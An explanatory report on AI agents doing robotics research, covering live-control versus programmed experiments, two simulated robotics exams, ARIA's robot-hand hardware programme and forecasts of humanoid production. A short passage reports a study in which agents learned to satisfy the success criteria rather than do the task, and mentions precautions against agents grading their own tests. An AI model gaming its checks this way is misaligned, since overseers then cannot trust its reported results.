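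Experiments have given conflicting results on whether an agent should control the robot live or write a program in advance. Jia and colleagues adapted a rival system called ASPIRE, which prepares programs in simulation and refines them on the robot. Its pyramid program succeeded 25 times out of 25 in simulation but only once in 10 attempts on the real robot, while the live agent succeeded 10 times out of 10. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, a live agent spent 40 minutes per attempt waiting for the model and finished none of 15 attempts in the time allowed. Ruan and colleagues' prepared programs succeeded 2.4 times as often as GPT-6 Astra controlling the hands live, although the live agent caught up when it had ten times as many steps.

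Much of the disagreement comes from the test conditions. Jia and colleagues allowed two hours per attempt and let the agent write programs as it went, while the live agent in the SimEX comparison had to choose each movement separately. A live agent can handle surprises if it has time to think, and a prepared program works quickly and with little compute as long as the real table resembles the simulator.

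### Who sets up the robot and keeps the score

These results support part of the claim that an AI able to do top-level research would soon solve robotics. Agents can already run many of the field's experiments, and stronger models get better results. But the physical tests were all small jobs within reach of one or two mounted arms, and people built the robots, wrote the low-level control software and chose the tasks. ENPIRE's grippers limit their own force, so a bad attempt stalls instead of breaking something. Xiao and colleagues also thank five people for operating the fleet. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes two agents that improve programs on real robots, with one directing the research and the other writing the code, but people still supply the goal and a list of the objects, positions and variations to cover. An AI that matched top researchers could write that list, but it couldn't physically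 install the robot arms.

Agents can also learn to satisfy the test instead of doing the task. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) compared agents that could read the success criteria with agents that learned only from successful attempts. On 16 tasks, the agents that could read the criteria succeeded 51.6% of the time and the others 27.8%. But the lead disappeared when researchers judged the same attempts by criteria that matched the instructions.

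This is a particular concern for agents that write their own tests, as they do in ENPIRE and SimEX. As a precaution, ENPIRE's tests stay fixed during the research, and Hu and colleagues evaluated SimEX on tasks the agent had not seen. *SEAR* (2026), which compares seven leading models as robot developers, also records whether the builders of earlier systems graded the final policy on information the agent could not access.

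Nearly all the favourable numbers come from the people who built the systems. Methods did far worse when another team tested them, as ASPIRE did for Jia and colleagues and the ENPIRE version did for Hu and colleagues. Researchers probably put less effort into a rival's system than into their own. But a factory that bought such a system would also be adapting it to a different robot without its inventors, so these poor results may predict its performance there better than the inventors' own results do.

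Demonstrating higher reliability would also take much more robot time. Fifty successes in a row, the target for ENPIRE's agents, are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Being fairly confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At two minutes per trial, as in SimEX, that would take 100 hours. With about six hours of thinking, the physical share of the total time would rise from 3% to about 94%. A hundred robots could finish the tests in an hour if there were a reliable way to reset them.

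## Two robotics exams for AI agents

The builders of ENPIRE and SimEX ran their own trials. Two exams from late 2026 instead each give ordinary commercial coding agents the same simulated robot tasks and grade them with programs the agents cannot alter. One mainly tests whether an agent can make a robot perform a task, and the other mainly tests whether it can do a robotics engineer's job.

### The same task under three sets of rules

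*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,156 tasks for 47 simulated robots, from single arms to humanoids and drones. Most of the tasks are adapted from existing benchmarks, but 411 are new, such as untying a knot, turning the page of a book and playing badminton. The agent can choose to send the robot one movement at a time, write a program that controls it, or train a policy. It has between 30 minutes and four hours.

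Many of the tasks come in more than one setting:

- **Privileged:** the agent has the simulator itself. It can read the exact position of every object and start again as often as it likes. It usually hands in a recording of the robot's movements, which the grading program replays.
- **Standard:** the agent has only what a real robot would have, such as camera images and joint readings. Most tasks allow no resets, but the simulation pauses while the agent thinks.
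- **Realtime:** the same as Standard, except that the world keeps moving while the agent thinks.

Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on a core set of 456 hard tasks. These are the success rates of four of them, in per cent:

| Agent | Standard (456 tasks) | Privileged (391) | Realtime (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6 | 77.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1 | 42.7 | 9.3 |
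| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 37.6 | 7.4 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 33.6% on the core set, from which Wang and colleagues left out tasks they judged easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, had solved in a trial run. The score therefore does not mean that Astra can do a third of what robots are asked to do. Success rates on the other 700 tasks are higher. Because Luna and Astra belong to the same family, the selection may have removed tasks that Astra would find easy. Some of the failures may also be on tasks that nobody could solve under the Standard rules, since 392 of the 1,156 tasks have no worked solution.

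The columns cover different tasks, so a fair comparison between settings uses only the 391 tasks that have both a Standard and a Privileged version. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of these in Privileged and 30% in Standard. Of the 303 tasks it solved in Privileged, where it had access to the simulator, it failed 191 in Standard, where it had to rely on the robot's sensors.

On the 54 tasks with a Realtime version, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the environment paused while it was thinking and 17 when the environment kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. To cope with their slowness, the agents wrote programs in 97% of the Realtime attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled. In a badminton match, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. The model revised the program whenever play paused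 and won 11–4. A slow model can therefore handle some fast tasks if it can code the right reaction beforehand, which Binder expects it to do for factory arms.

### What a second chance is worth

The Privileged setting differs from Standard in two main ways: the agent knows exactly where everything is, and it can try again. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each advantage separately on the 391 tasks:

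| What GPT-6 Astra had | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28 |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45 |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53 |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68 |
| The full simulator | 77 |

(The first figure is 28% and not 30% because these runs used the Realtime rules for tasks that depend on timing.)

Resets helped more than perfect knowledge of the scene. They also let the agent save a point in the task and return to it, so it could practise the hard step repeatedly without redoing the easy ones. Of the successes with resets, 66% came from an attempt that started at a saved point.

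The difference is clearest in steps that need precision, such as fitting a part into a tight space. In Privileged, agents failed 22% of both the precise steps they reached and the coarse ones, such as putting an object into a box. In Standard, they failed 56% of the precise steps and 38% of the coarse ones. Wang and colleagues then reran 91 tests that GPT-6 Astra had failed at a precise step. With no extra help, it solved 19% of them, so part of any single score is luck. Knowing the exact state raised that only to 21%, but resets raised it to 36%. A likely reason is that an agent can learn how a peg and a hole will rub and jam by trying, but not from their positions alone.

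Nobody can put a half-threaded rope on a real workbench back exactly as it was. ENPIRE's reset routine is the closest physical equivalent to an exact reset, and it needs a task that a robot can undo. Retries are therefore part of the physical work in the research cycle, unless a simulator is good enough to practise in.

### Where attempts go wrong

Wang and colleagues divided most of the core tasks into steps and had other AI agents label the step at which each attempt failed. The strongest three agents, which come from three different companies, tended to fail at the same step of a task. When two of them failed a task, they failed at the same step 56% of the time, compared with 31% if failures were spread at random. In one household task, a robot has to put three batteries into a wastebasket. All three agents dropped in the first battery, then tipped the robot over on the way to the second.

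Steps that change a material, such as wiping or pouring, failed most often, at 66%, compared with 45% for steps that move the robot's whole body, such as walking, and 20% for steps like opening a door. Each category occurs mostly in particular groups of tasks, so the rates do not prove that pouring is harder than walking. The labels also do not distinguish an agent that misjudged where something was from one that moved the robot badly.

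Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a key at least nine times before its best attempt, which hit the face of the lock about 9 millimetres from the keyhole. GPT-6 Astra knocked over a glass jar while pushing its lid. Even with the full simulator, GPT-6 Astra took 40 minutes to drive one bolt into a piece of IKEA furniture, because its hex key turned only 120 degrees at a time. It ran out of time on the second bolt.

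The three agents did not all solve the same tests, though. Together they solved 48% of the Standard tests, compared with 34% for GPT-6 Astra. Each agent made only one attempt per test, so some of that gain comes from having three tries.

### A soccer match that only trained policies won

In one task, the agent must win a soccer match between teams of two humanoid robots. It has to control every joint, so it first needs a way to make the robots walk. Wang and colleagues set the task in two versions. One came with a graphics processor, a reinforcement-learning library, copies of the match to train in, and instructions that included an example of training a walking policy. The other had only ordinary processors.

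With the training tools, agents in the Standard and Realtime settings trained a policy in 17 of 20 attempts. They won four matches, all with a policy they had trained. Without the tools, they wrote walking motions by hand and lost or drew all 20 matches. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with the tools. Without them, its robots fell 59 times and it lost 3–13.

This is useful evidence for the researcher argument because the agents produced low-level control, which Project Fetch had not asked of its models. They took at most four hours, working in simulation with the library supplied. But the two versions differ in several ways and the result covers a single match, so it does not show which of the tools mattered. When agents had the full simulator, all five winning attempts skipped the research and reused the opponent's walking network.

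### RLE-Bench: the engineer's job

In the soccer match the agent could choose whether to train a policy. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RLE-BENCH*, ask for that kind of engineering directly. (This is a different Ma from the one who led Eureka.) Their exam has 51 simulated tasks in four areas:

- **Control:** for example, operating a kitchen robot, or writing tools and a manual that a different agent must then use on a task it has never seen
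- **Policy training:** for example, training a humanoid to copy a dance, or designing a vision-language-action model from scratch
- **Perception:** for example, emptying a bin of loose steel brackets using cameras and a force sensor
- **Mechanical design:** a wheeled base for robot arms, and a mechanism that balances the weight of a remote-control arm

The agent has a few hours and hands in a program, a trained network or a design file, which a hidden test then scores. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and the overall index gives the four areas equal weight. Ma and colleagues tested eleven models. Averaging the published scores within each area gives this picture for five of them:

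| Model | Control | Policy training | Perception | Mechanical design | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 71 | 82 | 58 | 73.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 72 | 65 | 53 | 64.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 70 | 39 | 54 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 58 | 40 | 51 | 48.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 45 | 8 | 34 | 24.3 |

The scores include partial credit, so 73.4 does not mean that GPT-6 Astra completed 73% of the work. It led mainly because it used camera images better. In the bracket task it cleared every bin, at about nine parts a minute. Some tasks had versions with ready-made software for recognising objects and planning grasps. This software helped most models, but GPT-6 Astra did about as well without it.

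Policy training was much closer, and Ma and colleagues note that it resembles ordinary machine-learning work. Four models trained policies that kept a simulated humanoid on its feet through more than 90% of clips of dancing, fighting and running. The models started from a supplied training environment and a standard algorithm, so they were again applying known methods skillfully.

The vision-language-action tasks exposed a weakness that matters more for real robots. The agents' policies did worse under unfamiliar conditions, which a robot would also face in a new warehouse. During development, agents could ask for a test of their current policy, and most used these tests to improve it. When the final exam resembled the tests, final scores were within 5 points of development scores. When the exam added disturbances the agents had not seen, final scores fell 19 points below development scores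 on one set of tasks and 41 points on the other. Several agents had guessed this would happen and trained against disturbances they invented, but none closed the gap.

Mechanical design was the lowest-scoring area for the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models had to design a base that could carry any of three commercial arms and let each one reach twelve points on a shelf while holding a weight, without tipping over. Every model's design was mostly valid as a structure, and GPT-6 Astra's reached nearly all the shelf points. But all the designs scored zero for static stability, the margin by which the loaded robot stays upright when still. The score counts only the worst of the three arms, and the test may be unusually strict, since no model passed it. Even so, Ma and colleagues conclude that no model made consistently sound design decisions, especially when the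 physical effects were delayed or indirect.

General ability also made little difference on the remote-control arm task. GPT-5.6 Terra, which came last in the exam overall, scored 48, and Claude Fable 5.1, which came second, scored 49. The gaps between models were much smaller in this area than in control or perception, but the area had only two tasks, so the evidence is limited.

### GPT-6 Astra outside the two exams

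Other groups have tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks it first, ahead of 40 policies that developers had trained for robots. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the best of those policies and 0.9% for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But on the tasks that need precision, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 4% of the time, while the two policies ranked just below it reached 17% and 20%.

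*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* raised the RoboDojo success rate much further in October 2026, to 81.9%, by letting the model learn from recorded demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The average attempt then took more than three hours. Much of the gain came from the model noticing failed grasps and trying again, which works in a simulator that waits for the model and has no hardware to wear out. Retrying did not help when a cup had already tipped over and spilled.

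The same study ran the model on eight real robots without demonstrations. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug and folded cloth in 2 of 4. Longer attempts also caused problems on real hardware. A humanoid trial took over an hour, about 90% of it spent thinking, and an overheating torso ended both runs of a flower-collecting task on another robot. Jia and colleagues got GPT-6 Astra to assemble real parts with less than a millimetre of clearance, so the plug result isn't a fixed limit. Performance also depends on the software around the model. In the Embodied First Exam, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tests in OpenAI's Codex and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

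Pairing GPT-6 Astra with a trained policy helps with its weakness at contact. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a vision-language-action model alone succeeded on 7% of RoboDojo attempts and GPT-6 Astra alone on 16%. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed and corrected the other model's proposed movements, they succeeded on 26%, or 54% with demonstrations. The robot company Galbot reports a similar result, 48% on part of the benchmark, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). It also found that GPT-6 Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when it controlled a many-fingered hand directly. These results support Binder's idea of a slow model working with a fast network, and also the objection that someone still has to train the network.

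Practice seems to help agents control real hardware. Wang and colleagues had two agents play a buzz wire game, in which a real robot arm must guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra covered 65% of the wire on average in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from 35% to 63%. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) reports that experience from simulation roughly halved the time the model took to press a real lift button. Both tests were very small, with eight trials per agent in the first and twelve trials in total in the second.

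### Good at software, unreliable with objects

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date. That is OpenAI's judgment of its own product, but the model also came first on RLE-Bench, where agents submit programs and trained networks. Even so, it knocked over jars and solved only 34% of the Standard tests in the Embodied First Exam. If cognitive ability automatically became physical skill, a model this good at software should have done better.

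The 34% means little on its own, because Wang and colleagues chose how hard the exam was and could have raised every score by putting the easy tasks back. The fairest human comparison would be a person working through the same cameras and commands, who might also knock over a few jars. But the contrast does suggest that a model can be among the best at writing software and still be unreliable at handling objects, as Moravec's paradox would predict. This counts against the second premise of the operator argument, that an AI able to do a remote worker's job will also learn to run machines.

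However, physical skill is rising along with general ability. GPT-5.5 could do almost nothing on RoboDojo, while GPT-6 Astra beat every specialised policy on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 for control on RLE-Bench, and Claude Opus 5 scored 51. Outsiders can't rule out that part of this rise comes from companies starting to train their models on simulated robots, rather than from general ability. Either way, a comparison made in late 2026 may not describe the models of 2027.

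Software work also has advantages that the Standard setting lacks. A programmer can read the whole program and undo a bad change, so a wrong attempt usually wastes only time. The Privileged setting gives a robot task much the same conditions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 77% in it. So its trouble in the Standard setting seems to come largely from incomplete information and mistakes it cannot undo, and less from being unable to work out what the robot should do. An AI researcher could therefore solve tasks in a simulator and use the solutions to train a policy that needs only cameras. Wang and colleagues suggest the Privileged setting as a source of such training data. The policy would still have to cross the sim-to-real gap.

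None of these models matches top researchers across the board, as the AI in the original claim would, and a system that did might do far better on both exams. The exams are therefore better evidence about the order in which AI gains abilities than about how long the last ones will take.

The stability result is harder to excuse in this way because it involves no robot skill. Whether a loaded base tips over depends on where its weight sits relative to its wheels, which is school physics, and the instructions listed stability among the requirements. GPT-6 Astra could surely have produced the formula. It had two hours, a simulator and a preview of the scene to check its design, but the base it submitted earned no credit for staying upright with every arm it had to carry.

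## Designing better robot bodies: the ARIA dexterity programme

The mechanical designs in RLE-Bench only had to work in simulation. Improving a real robot's body also means making parts, fitting them together and running them until they fail. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has paid for this kind of work since 2024. According to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*, its dexterity programme has £94 million and has funded 26 teams, most of them working on robot hands or their parts. ARIA argues that robot bodies have not kept up with AI. A hardware funder would be expected to think so, but its projects show what the work involves.

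### What today's parts cannot do

An electric motor is most efficient when it spins fast and pushes weakly. A robot that lifts a box next to a person has to move slowly and push hard, so engineers add a gearbox, which trades speed for turning force (torque). techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025), a guest article from the ARIA programme, lists the drawbacks. Gearboxes add weight and cost, and the slack between their teeth makes movements less accurate. They also multiply the motor's inertia and make the joint hard to push backwards, so a finger doesn't easily give way when it bumps into something. Motors also become less efficient as they shrink, which is a problem for joints as small as a knuckle.

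Robot hands therefore tend to be weak. According to figures in Inference Magazine, a Shadow Dexterous Hand can carry about 4 kilograms and the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 about 9, while an average man can lift 20 or more in each hand. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, a post in the newsletter It Can Think, explains that designers who want more power in a small hand may have to use fewer motors, which leaves fewer joints that can move independently.

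Brooks complained that nobody knows which touch signals to record, but the engineers who make touch sensors have more basic problems. In ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), Zaki Hussein, who founded the sensor company Touchlab, explains that a sensor is part of the contact it measures, so a surface that is too rigid distorts the force. The surface has to give a little, like skin, and still be durable. Sensors that do well in a laboratory often wear out too quickly, give inconsistent readings for the same contact, or are hard to fit into a hand.

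### Muscles, joints and skin

Artimus Robotics, an American company, is working with the University of Bristol on artificial muscles called HASEL actuators. Each is a flexible pouch of insulating liquid with electrodes over part of its surface. A voltage pulls the electrodes together and squeezes the liquid into the rest of the pouch, which bulges and shortens, so it pulls like a muscle and needs no gearbox. *Power from Potential* (2026) explains that if the voltage breaks through the liquid, the liquid flows back and restores the insulation. The same failure in a solid insulator can destroy the muscle.

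A year into the project, Nick Kellaris of Artimus reported in ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on* that the muscles produced ten times as much force for their weight as at the start. The team had also built a first hand with them. In February 2026 Artimus announced on RoboticsTomorrow that its newest muscles had more than twice the mechanical output of the previous generation. Both claims come from the company and compare its muscles only with its own earlier ones, so they don't show how close such a hand comes to a person's. Outside the programme, a group at ETH Zurich has built a hand driven entirely by HASEL muscles, which monitors the muscles' electric current instead of using separate sensors. *A Sensorless, Inherently Compliant Anthropomorphic Musculoskeletal Hand Driven by Electrohydraulic Actuators* (2026) still calls fitting these muscles into highly dexterous hands a challenge.

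Sangtera is trying to build a powerful gearless actuator that fits inside a finger joint, whereas most robot hands use cables to pull the fingers. The device relies on surface tension, and the company claims it has hundreds of times the torque density of conventional actuators and loses no efficiency at small sizes.

Touchlab's contribution is TACTO, an electronic skin for fingertips. The company prints it from a material that measures how force spreads across the surface, and software looks for the first tiny movement of an object about to slide. In one experiment, a robot used it to hold melting ice. Hussein concluded that detecting slip may not need the most elaborate sensors or very fast readings. In June 2026, Touchlab and Shadow Robot showed the skin on Shadow's robot hand at a robotics conference, where it kept working through repeated demonstrations by different people. Rich Walker,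 a director of Shadow, says a revealing test would be reliably unscrewing lids from bottles of different sizes and materials, which is much harder than doing it once.

### Where the time goes

The Artimus project gives a fair idea of which parts of hardware research an AI could speed up:

| Step | What it involves | What an AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Choosing materials, the shape of the pouches and the control method | Nearly all of it |
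| Simulating | Predicting how a finger will bend, press and grip | Nearly all of it, including the setting up |
| Making samples | Turning film, liquid and conductors into working muscles | The planning and, later, the design of machines to do it |
| Testing | Measuring force, speed and contraction | Running the instruments and analysing the results |
| Wear testing | Running muscles until they weaken or fail | The choice of samples, and perhaps the length of some tests |

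The easiest gain is in the second row. Efi Psomopoulou, who leads the Bristol side, says in ARIA's *New material systems for HASEL actuators* (2025) that turning a finger design into a model the simulator could use took longer than expected, because the team had to convert files and adjust settings by hand. A coding agent could probably do this now. Improving the materials is harder. Kellaris says that the muscles have mostly used films developed for capacitors, and that films made specially for them have enormous potential. An AI could propose a hundred such films in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to make them.

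Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Robotic Testing Platform for Pipelined Discovery of Resilient Soft Actuators*, timed some of these steps for a related type of muscle, a rubbery film between stretchable electrodes. Two other ARIA teams, Pliantics and Elysium, are developing muscles of this type. Making a batch of 16 samples by hand took about eight hours. A machine with two test stations then tested each sample for up to three hours, so a batch in which every sample lasted the full three hours would have taken a day to test.

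The tests showed that better materials made the muscles last 22% longer in slow use and about twice as long in fast use. Much of the difference came from the paste that connects the muscle to its wire, which earlier research had mostly ignored. The best paste was an ordinary carbon grease. A clever researcher might have suspected that the paste mattered, but could hardly have calculated which one was best, because this kind of wear is extremely hard to model, according to Li and colleagues.

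Three hours is also very short for a working part. A factory hand that closes every ten seconds, day and night, closes about 3.2 million times a year. Testing that many movements takes 36 days at one a second and under 18 hours at 50 a second, but Li and colleagues warn that large numbers of fast cycles do not accurately reflect how the material degrades. A rushed test could therefore pass a muscle that later fails in use. Durability also depends on temperature. In *A Soft Robotic Demonstration in the Stratosphere* (2026), muscles made from one silicone rubber survived 10,000 cycles at room temperature but degraded significantly in heat and cold.

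### A twelve-week design cycle

To see what this does to the speed of research, take an invented design cycle of 12 weeks, with four weeks at the desk and eight in the workshop, making and testing parts. The physical share s is 8/12, or two thirds. With unlimited thinking speed, the speed-up is

1 / s = 12/8 = 1.5

An AI that thinks only ten times as fast already reaches 1.43, so almost all the benefit comes early.

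Building prototypes in parallel lets researchers answer more questions in each cycle, so the project needs fewer cycles, but it doesn't shorten those eight weeks. For example, Li and colleagues compared three pastes and five electrode concentrations. To save samples, they varied one at a time and tested only seven of the 15 possible combinations. The best combination for fast use was not among the seven, so they had to make and test another round. Testing all 15 at once would have taken about twice as many samples but one fewer round.

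Suppose the invented project needs ten cycles in a row. In this table, each row adds one more improvement to those above it, and the numbers of cycles are made up as well:

| Improvement | Cycles | Weeks per cycle | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 120 | 1 |
| Unlimited thinking speed | 10 | 8 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Many prototypes per cycle | 5 | 8 | 40 | 3 |
| Better simulation and choice of tests | 2 | 8 | 16 | 7.5 |
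| Workshop twice as fast | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

So the limit of 1.5 applies only to the benefit of faster thinking. A better researcher also wastes fewer cycles, which matters more in this example. But if the finished hand needs a six-month endurance test before anyone will buy it, the project takes 146 weeks without the improvements and 34 with all of them, so the speed-up falls from 15 to 4.3.

The work in the last row also requires skilled manual labour, which a research AI doesn't supply. Li and colleagues want a laboratory that makes, tests and improves muscles by itself. People still cut the layers, connect the wires and load the samples, and automating those steps would take dexterous robots. Better robot hands would therefore speed up the development of even better ones, but the first rounds depend on human technicians. An AI could direct many more technicians, as Forethought imagines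 for factories.

Artimus and Touchlab also had a lot of work to do after the first good sample. Hussein lists the mechanical design, electronics, communication, calibration, software and testing needed to turn a promising sensor and a working hand into one system. In late 2026 ARIA was looking for a partner to run a physical hub where robotics teams could turn their advances into complete products. It offered up to £10 million for the partner and up to £20 million more for projects.

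### Robot bodies that AI helped to design

The best-known early example is a tomato harvester. For *Can Large Language Models design a Robot?* (2023), Stella, Della Santina and Hughes asked ChatGPT which crop would be most valuable to automate, then chose among the design options it offered. It suggested materials, components, a mechanism and code. People finished the drawings, corrected the code, built the gripper and tried it on a real crop. EPFL's *Researchers unveil first Chat-GPT-designed robot* calls it a working harvester, but neither account includes a success rate. Stella and colleagues expected people to remain in charge of the technical work for the foreseeable future, and thought it debatable whether a language model could go substantially beyond what roboticists already knew. Hughes now leads an ARIA project on designing robot hands automatically, one of several in the programme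 that use AI or other software to design the hardware.

By 2026 language models were producing complete designs. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) used them to design continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk. The researchers 3D-printed and assembled three of the designs, then tested them on the same tasks as in simulation. The robots did meaningful work, but a significant gap between simulation and reality remained. For example, the simulator let a tendon run straight through parts that a real cable has to go round.

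*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) describes a more cautious method, in which the language model writes down the engineering problem, including the physical relationships and the limits a design must respect. People can check and correct this description, and a conventional optimiser then picks the design. This might have prevented the stability failure in RLE-Bench, because every candidate would have had to meet the condition "must not tip over".

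Other researchers design the body and its controller together, an approach called co-design. The two depend on each other, since a soft fingertip can make up for a crude grip. But nobody can judge a new body until a controller has been trained for it, so each candidate takes a lot of computing to test, and a good body can lose at first because its controller has not yet adapted to it. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) lists remedies, such as giving controllers time to adapt before comparing bodies, or designing controllers that transfer from one body to another. An AI with plenty of computing power could run a great many of these searches.

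Most co-design research is about walking and other movement, and *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) says systematic work on handling objects is only beginning. It does cite Yi and colleagues, who chose a soft gripper's stiffness together with the way it grasps. Their gripper significantly outperformed manual designs in simulation and in physical tests. As with the harvester and the printed robots, the method chose the shape or stiffness of fairly simple parts. None of these projects produced a new kind of muscle or sensor, and much of ARIA's money is for developing those.

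### Is hardware research an intelligence problem?

Inference Magazine, which doubts that perfect software would be enough, uses the ARIA projects to argue that hardware research is only partly an intelligence problem. Many of the necessary inventions involve new materials. AI is very useful for finding these materials and modelling their behaviour, but it needs data from real experiments to learn from and to refine the search. Very good AI would therefore reduce the need for prototypes but not eliminate it, and making prototypes would become the limit on progress.

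One reply is that existing bodies may be good enough, as Binder's audit suggests for most industrial work. ARIA's programme director, Jenny Read, rejects a version of this in her founding paper, *Robot Dexterity* (2024). She criticises the habit of building a body first and adding the intelligence afterwards, which leads people to assume that if a human operator can do a task with a robot, the hardware must be suitable. She argues that the human brain is extraordinarily good at working around bad hardware, so robots that copy this approach will need ever more computing power for a problem that probably has simpler solutions.

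This objection is weaker than it looks against a general AI. Such an AI could presumably work around bad hardware too, so Read's point implies that running existing robots would be expensive rather than impossible. Her objection is stronger where the body lacks something that no operator can supply. A hand that can carry 4 kilograms won't lift a 20-kilogram sack, whoever controls it.

Better simulation could replace some physical tests. ARIA funds the company Vsim to build a fast simulator for the other teams, and Vsim reports that training a robot for a task now takes minutes instead of hours, which saves time on the controller. The Bristol team's model lets the team refine a finger before building it, so they need fewer prototypes. Neither tool predicts how a new film or skin will age, and an AI would need results from long wear tests before it could predict this.

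The dispute therefore depends on what kind of hardware robots need. If an AI can build a good hand from motors and sensors already on sale, whose strength and lifetime manufacturers have measured, it could do most of the design at a computer, and a few prototypes might be enough. If the hand needs new muscles and a durable skin, the AI has to wait for samples. ARIA aims to transform robot hands in five years. Assuming that human teams would meet that target, the invented cycle's speedup of 1.5 would shorten the work to three years and four months, and its speedup of 15 would shorten it to four months, not counting any long endurance test.

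## Factories and parts: how fast humanoid robot production could grow

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how long it would take to build factories for humanoid robots once a good design exists. It assumed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, that demand for them was therefore almost unlimited, and that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers built the factories. The estimate tests the fourth premise of the original argument, that factories could make robots in large numbers soon after someone had designed them.

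### Sixteen thousand humanoids

Epoch AI estimated how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

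If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Epoch AI doubts this trend for two reasons. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easy, but going from 500,000 to a million is much harder. And most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because today's robots can do little useful work.

So far, output has stayed close to the trend. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Doubling every six months would bring the year's total to 64,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months. But these counts are rough. Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1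 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports another firm's estimate of 19,100 for the first half, while Counterpoint's figures imply about 22,000.

The doubts about demand have held up too. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to robots that serve visitors in theme parks, shops and other public places, and says factories and warehouses are still at the trial stage. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, Chinese regulators have slowed stock-market listings of humanoid makers while they check whether income from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand.

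### Tanks, rubber and drones

One of Epoch AI's two methods looks at what happened when sudden demand hit other industries. For each case, it compares how many times larger output became each year before and after the shock:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
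| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Epoch AI takes a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases it considers most comparable, leaving out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. It then assumes the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year. Multiplying that growth rate by 1.4 or 2.2 gives 3.5 or 5.5 times a year. After three years, output would be roughly 9 million or 34 million a year. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 30 million.

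The answer depends heavily on the growth rate just before the shock. If humanoid output were doubling only once a year by then, the same calculation would give about 4 to 17 million. Epoch AI doesn't know whether its cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. The market for a machine that replaces a worker could be far larger than any wartime order, but wartime governments could force whole industries to switch products. Even so, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

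### Buildings and workers

The other method is to list what a robot boom would need and identify which inputs would run short. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory in China would take six to nine months to build, drawing on Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A new factory takes Western manufacturers two years or more, but they could convert existing car plants in six to ten months.

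Epoch AI bases its floor space estimate on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes the factory could make 60% of that, which is about the same number of units per square foot as a car plant. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them.

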